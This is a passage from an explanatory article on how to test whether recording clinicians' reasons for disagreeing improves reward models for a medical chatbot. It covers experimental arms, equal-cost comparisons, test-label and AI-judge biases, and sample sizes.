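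The choice of candidate replies matters too. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models. When every candidate reply reflects similar values, votes can't show what people with other values would prefer. Prompting the models to produce different candidates greatly improved how well alignment methods learned the differences in people's preferences. For the clinicians, this means comparing a cautious reply with one that engages with the user's reasons, instead of comparing two versions of the same warning.

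A developer who can predict which reply a user would accept must still decide whether the chatbot should give it. Someone who wants to stop an antidepressant abruptly may well prefer a chatbot that doesn't object. For medical safety, the developer will probably need one policy, and should use it to choose the preferred reply in each affected pair. Majority vote also produces one answer, but it leaves the policy to whichever clinicians were on the panel, and the answer can change from one pair to the next. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents. The developer could likewise train on the caution-first policy and keep P5's vote and reason, so that anyone who later reconsiders the policy can see the case against it.

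## Testing the method fairly against majority vote

There is no published test of whether recorded causes are worth paying for, so a developer who wants to know will have to run one. Comparing a model trained on majority labels with one trained on the full record, the obvious experiment, would not be enough. If the second model did better, the improvement could come from the votes, the categories, the extra money spent or the choice of test.

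### Six versions of the training data

The developer could take 1,000 preference pairs, each with five clinicians' votes and a completed record. It could then train the same reward model on six versions of the data, called arms. The second column shows the antidepressant pair.

| Arm | Training data | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Majority vote | A wins | – | – |
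| 2. All votes | Three examples that A wins, two that B wins | Arm 3 | How training presents the votes |
| 3. Soft labels | 60% A, 40% B | Arm 1 | The value of keeping the split |
| 4. Soft labels with difficulty | The same, plus a difficulty score | Arm 3 | The value of the score |
| 5. Soft labels with categories | The same, plus the recorded categories | Arms 3 and 4 | The total effect of the categories, and their effect beyond showing that a pair is hard |
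| 6. Soft labels with shuffled categories | The same, plus another pair's categories | Arm 5 | Whether the categories have to match the pairs |

Arms 2 and 3 are included partly to show how noisy the experiment is, since they give the model the same training signal on average. If their results differ by two points, a two-point difference between other arms may also be noise.

The difficulty arm has a precedent in *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey that also compared training methods on six language and image datasets. One method used majority labels but gave items more weight when raters agreed about them. Accuracy rose by five points on one dataset and changed by less than a point on the other five. Another method predicts the level of agreement as an extra output. The developer could use extra outputs in arms 4, 5 and 6, so that these arms differ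 mainly in what the outputs predict.

### Why one arm needs the wrong categories

An extra output can improve a model even if its labels are useless, because the additional task may keep the network from overfitting its main labels. Categories can also change the votes. When P4 admits to missing the word "suddenly", the soft label for A rises from 60% to 80%. In the shuffled arm, some other 3 to 2 pair gets the same correction, although nobody misread it. If both arms improve equally, the gain came from more confident labels and did not depend on whose vote was wrong.

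*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) used this kind of control for a different question. The researchers added layers for raters' sociodemographic groups to a model of toxicity ratings, then compared this model with a version that assigned raters to groups at random. The model with the real groups did not perform significantly better.

The developer should shuffle categories only among pairs with the same vote split. Otherwise, a unanimous pair could receive a category that makes no sense for it, and the model would do badly for that reason alone. Some pairs will still get the right category by chance, so the comparison will somewhat understate what correct categories contribute. If four categories account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of disputes, the expected share of matches is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 30%.

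Arm 5 has to beat arm 3 (plain soft labels) as well as arm 6 (shuffled categories), because wrong categories can make the model worse. For example, arm 6 will sometimes teach the model to ask for a dose that the user has already given. The real categories in arm 5 could easily beat arm 6 without being any better than plain soft labels.

If the developer can afford it, a seventh arm trained on soft labels from the second votes, without any categories, would be useful. Clinicians reread each contested pair before they choose a category, and this arm would test whether the rereading may be what improves the data.

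### Spending the same amount

With equal numbers of pairs, the experiment shows whether categories contain useful information. To find out whether they are worth buying, the developer has to hold the cost equal too. At the earlier guesses of $50 a pair for votes and $77 for votes, reasons and categories, 1,000 complete records cost $77,000. The same money buys:

- five votes on each of 1,540 pairs, or
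- seven or eight votes on each of 1,000 pairs.

It isn't clear which of these alternatives is stronger. More votes make each soft label more precise, while more pairs cover more kinds of request. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, with a fixed budget, studies that collected one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies that collected two ratings on half as many documents. This supports collecting more pairs, but the result concerns evaluation, and training may differ. The developer should train models on both alternatives, choose the better one on validation data, and compare it with the categories on the test set. The cost of the categories should include the pilot and the time spent writing definitions.

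### How the test labels can decide the winner

Suppose 60% of clinicians prefer A. One model gives A a probability of 99% and another gives it 60%. Both choose A, so their accuracy is the same. If the developer scores their probabilities against the majority label, the first model has a log loss of 0.01 and the second 0.51. Against the clinicians' votes, the losses are 1.85 and 0.67, so the second model scores better.

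Majority labels can also count a better answer as wrong. If three of the five clinicians who label a test pair misread the same sentence, a model trained on corrected votes may be marked wrong for choosing the better answer. A model that has learned to ask for the missing dose gets no credit if the only answers the test accepts are A and B.

Uma and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure matters. They scored each model's accuracy against a single reference label, usually one that people had settled by reviewing conflicting answers, and its cross-entropy against the raters' votes (lower is better). Three of their datasets show the pattern:

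| Dataset | Measure | Trained on reference labels | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Accuracy | 89.1% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| | Cross-entropy | 3.35 | 2.58 | 1.36 |
| Photographs of scenes | Accuracy | 97.2% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| | Cross-entropy | 5.16 | 3.07 | 1.64 |
| Small photographs of objects | Accuracy | 65.6% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| | Cross-entropy | 2.61 | 2.63 | 1.11 |

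Uma and colleagues found that switching measures largely reversed the ranking of training methods. On the first two datasets, the models trained on reference labels were by far the most accurate but fit the votes worst. Models tended to score better when they were tested against the kind of label they had learned from.

However, this experiment didn't test models against majority votes, and models trained on soft labels still beat those trained on majority labels on all six datasets, even on accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. This comparison favors soft labels a little because the researchers tried four ways of calculating them and reported the best one for each dataset. When soft labels were plain vote shares, they did better than majority labels on four datasets and slightly worse on two. A fair test would tune each training method the same amount.

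A more recent study, *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026), held the reference labels fixed. It used 6,902 recordings of Italian speakers acting out emotions, each with votes from five listeners. The researchers trained small classifiers on top of existing speech models, using either the most common vote or all five votes as a soft label.

| Measure | Trained on the most common answer | Trained on soft labels |
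|---|---|---|
| Average recall across the seven emotions, against the most common answer (higher is better) | 0.731 | 0.736 |
| KL divergence from the votes (lower is better) | 1.223 | 0.510 |
| Brier score against the votes (lower is better) | 0.236 | 0.162 |

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares. KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so a perfect prediction scores zero. Soft labels barely changed which emotion the classifiers chose, so a developer who looked only at recall would see almost no benefit from keeping the votes. But the soft labels made the predicted probabilities much closer to the vote shares.

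Tied votes show how arbitrary a single test label can be. If two listeners hear joy, two hear surprise and one hears fear, the researchers pick whichever of the two leading emotions comes first in their list. On ties, soft-label training did worse than majority-vote training on recall but much better on KL divergence (0.671 compared with 2.121). Five clinicians choosing between two replies can't tie, but a 3 to 2 majority is nearly as fragile. The listeners' majority answer matched the emotion the speaker was trying to act in all 1,792 recordings where all five agreed, but in only 66% of those where exactly three did.

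A test against vote shares can have the opposite bias, favouring soft-label training, which aims directly at those shares. Part of soft-label training's advantage may also come from making predictions less confident in general, as the earlier results for label smoothing suggest. To correct for this, the developer can use validation data to fit one number per arm that raises or lowers the confidence of all its predictions, then score the adjusted predictions. An arm that still fits the votes better has learned something about which pairs divide people.

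Nor should the developer score the models on how well they predict the recorded categories, since only arm 5 has learned them. It would be fairer to use several measures that don't depend on the categories:

- accuracy on pairs where clinicians agree after a second look
- fit to the vote shares on contested pairs
- how often the model favours a clarifying question when a fact is missing, and how often it does so when the prompt already gives the fact

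For the last measure, the developer can delete the dose from complete prompts, so nobody has to judge which prompts are underspecified. Giordano and colleagues advise choosing the comparisons in advance, tuning on validation data and leaving the test set untouched until the end. They did not fully follow this advice, since they picked their best models by test results.

### Whose votes are in the test set

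Rankings can also depend on which annotators vote. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark in which 65 annotators judged answers from six models. They repeatedly ranked the models using only some of the annotators. A model's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.259 places with majority vote and 0.197 with their method.

The method estimates each annotator's error profile, as Dawid-Skene does, but keeps the resulting probabilities instead of rounding them to one label. For example, if an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a 30% chance of being partly right and a 50% chance of being right, it earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 points. A small change in the votes therefore changes the score only slightly, whereas it can flip a majority label.

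The improvement in stability is modest. With all annotators included, both methods ranked the six models in the same order. On two datasets with higher agreement, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, and on a small medical dataset with two annotators, majority vote was slightly steadier (0.503 compared with 0.587). A stable ranking can also be wrong, because the method treats a consistent minority view as error. For the six arms, it makes sense to repeat the ranking with different subsets of clinicians and report how often the winner changes, however the developer combines the votes.

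The clinicians who label the test set should not have labelled the training data, or the models may score better by learning those clinicians' habits. How many clinicians each pair needs depends on the measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety to simulate comparisons between a model that matched human raters and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. Detecting a significant difference in accuracy took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per item. Detecting one with a measure of fit to the votes took only 1,000 ratings, but with 100 raters per item.

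That second design covers ten items, far too few to represent what users ask a medical chatbot. The simulated difference between the models was also large. So the result is better evidence for collecting more than five votes per test item than for any particular number of votes.

Pandita and colleagues also found that results look too certain if the analysis ignores that the same people rate many items. Five clinicians who each judge 500 pairs don't supply 2,500 independent opinions, because an unusually cautious clinician is cautious throughout. In the safety data, accounting for this raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. In a dataset of toxic comments, it raised the number of ratings required for the accuracy metric from 500 to 2,500. The developer can account for repeated ratings by resampling clinicians as well as pairs when calculating margins of error.

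### AI judges and contested pairs

An AI judge could compare the arms' chatbots much more cheaply than clinicians could, but it may be least reliable where the arms differ most. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a judge named a winner instead of calling a tie:

| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the better reply | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| They disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
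| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The judge was somewhat less decisive when people saw a tie, but on MultiPref it was as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. When annotators disagreed about a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both replies refused, the judge tended to prefer one that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) and to reject one that plainly said it couldn't comply (22% wins, 71% losses).

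The researchers then used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. For six underspecified prompts, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another model's response in five of them.

A judge like this would penalise arm 5 for behaviour it learned from its categories. Suppose 20% of test prompts lack an important fact, and the arm 5 chatbot asks for it each time. If it loses five out of six of those comparisons and wins half of the rest, its overall win rate is 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 43%. The developer would see a win rate seven points below 50% even if every clinician preferred the questions. The real penalty could be much smaller or larger, because the five-out-of-six estimate comes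 from only six prompts.

Newer judges may behave differently, so the developer should first test the judge on pairs with known votes. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, but doing so here would remove the cases that the experiment is about. It would be better to use the judge for pairs on which clinicians agree, and new clinicians for contested pairs and clarifying questions. The clinicians should not know which arm produced a reply.

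### How many test items are enough

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained were mostly about 66% accurate on 500 test pairs. The 95% margin of error for one such model is

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 500) = 0.042

or about four points. They scored the models against every rater's vote, so the true margin is probably a little smaller, but several votes on one pair are not as informative as votes on several pairs. On MultiPref, the 1.5-point gap between Bradley-Terry with aggregated labels and with every vote is therefore too small to show which is better.

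For the difference between two models with separate test sets, the margin is about six points. A paired test does better by using the same pairs for both models and counting only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 50 such pairs out of 500, and the new model wins 30 of them. It is then two points more accurate, with a margin of

1.96 × √50 / 500 = 0.028

or 2.8 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 4.8 points, so even the paired test can't settle it with 500 pairs.

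The table shows how many pairs the developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The paired column assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of pairs.

| True gain in accuracy | Separate test sets, pairs per model | Same test set, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,100 | 490 |
| 2 points | 8,700 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 35,000 | 7,800 |

Testing for a two-point gain with five votes per pair would cost about $100,000, which is more than the training data.

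The average gain from categories could be smaller than that, because each category affects few pairs. If 39% of pairs are contested and 20% of those are underspecified, a ten-point gain on underspecified pairs raises overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. Detecting this in an ordinary test set would take about 12,000 pairs. If the developer tests only underspecified pairs, and exactly one of the models is right on 20% of them, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the ten-point gain. It therefore makes sense to include extra pairs of the kinds that categories should help with, then weight the results to estimate the effect on ordinary traffic.

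Adding test pairs doesn't remove the randomness of training, so the developer should repeat every arm and report how much the results vary. Giordano and colleagues trained each of their models five times, and Uma and colleagues trained theirs 10 or 30 times, depending on the dataset. Six arms also allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, testing all 15 at the usual 5% threshold would give a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Testing only three comparisons chosen in advance would reduce that chance to 14%.

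### Results that would count against categories

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Real and shuffled categories do equally well | Their content doesn't help. Any gain over soft labels comes from the extra outputs or more confident labels |
| Real categories beat shuffled ones but not soft labels | Wrong categories do harm, but right ones don't help |
| Difficulty scores do as well as categories | The model only needs to know which pairs are hard |
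| Second votes do as well as categories | Clinicians should reread contested pairs but needn't name the cause |
| Categories win with equal numbers of pairs but lose at equal cost | They contain useful information, but more votes are a better purchase |

A non-significant result alone shouldn't count against categories, since a small experiment would often produce one even if they worked. The developer should decide beforehand what gain would justify the cost. If that gain is two points, an interval from −0.8 to 1.2 points would be good evidence against paying for categories, while an interval from −3 to 5 would be inconclusive.

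The average could also hide opposite effects. For example, correcting misreadings might help while labels for taste add noise. The developer should therefore train versions of arm 5 that each leave out one category. These comparisons need new test data if the developer thinks of them only after seeing the main result.
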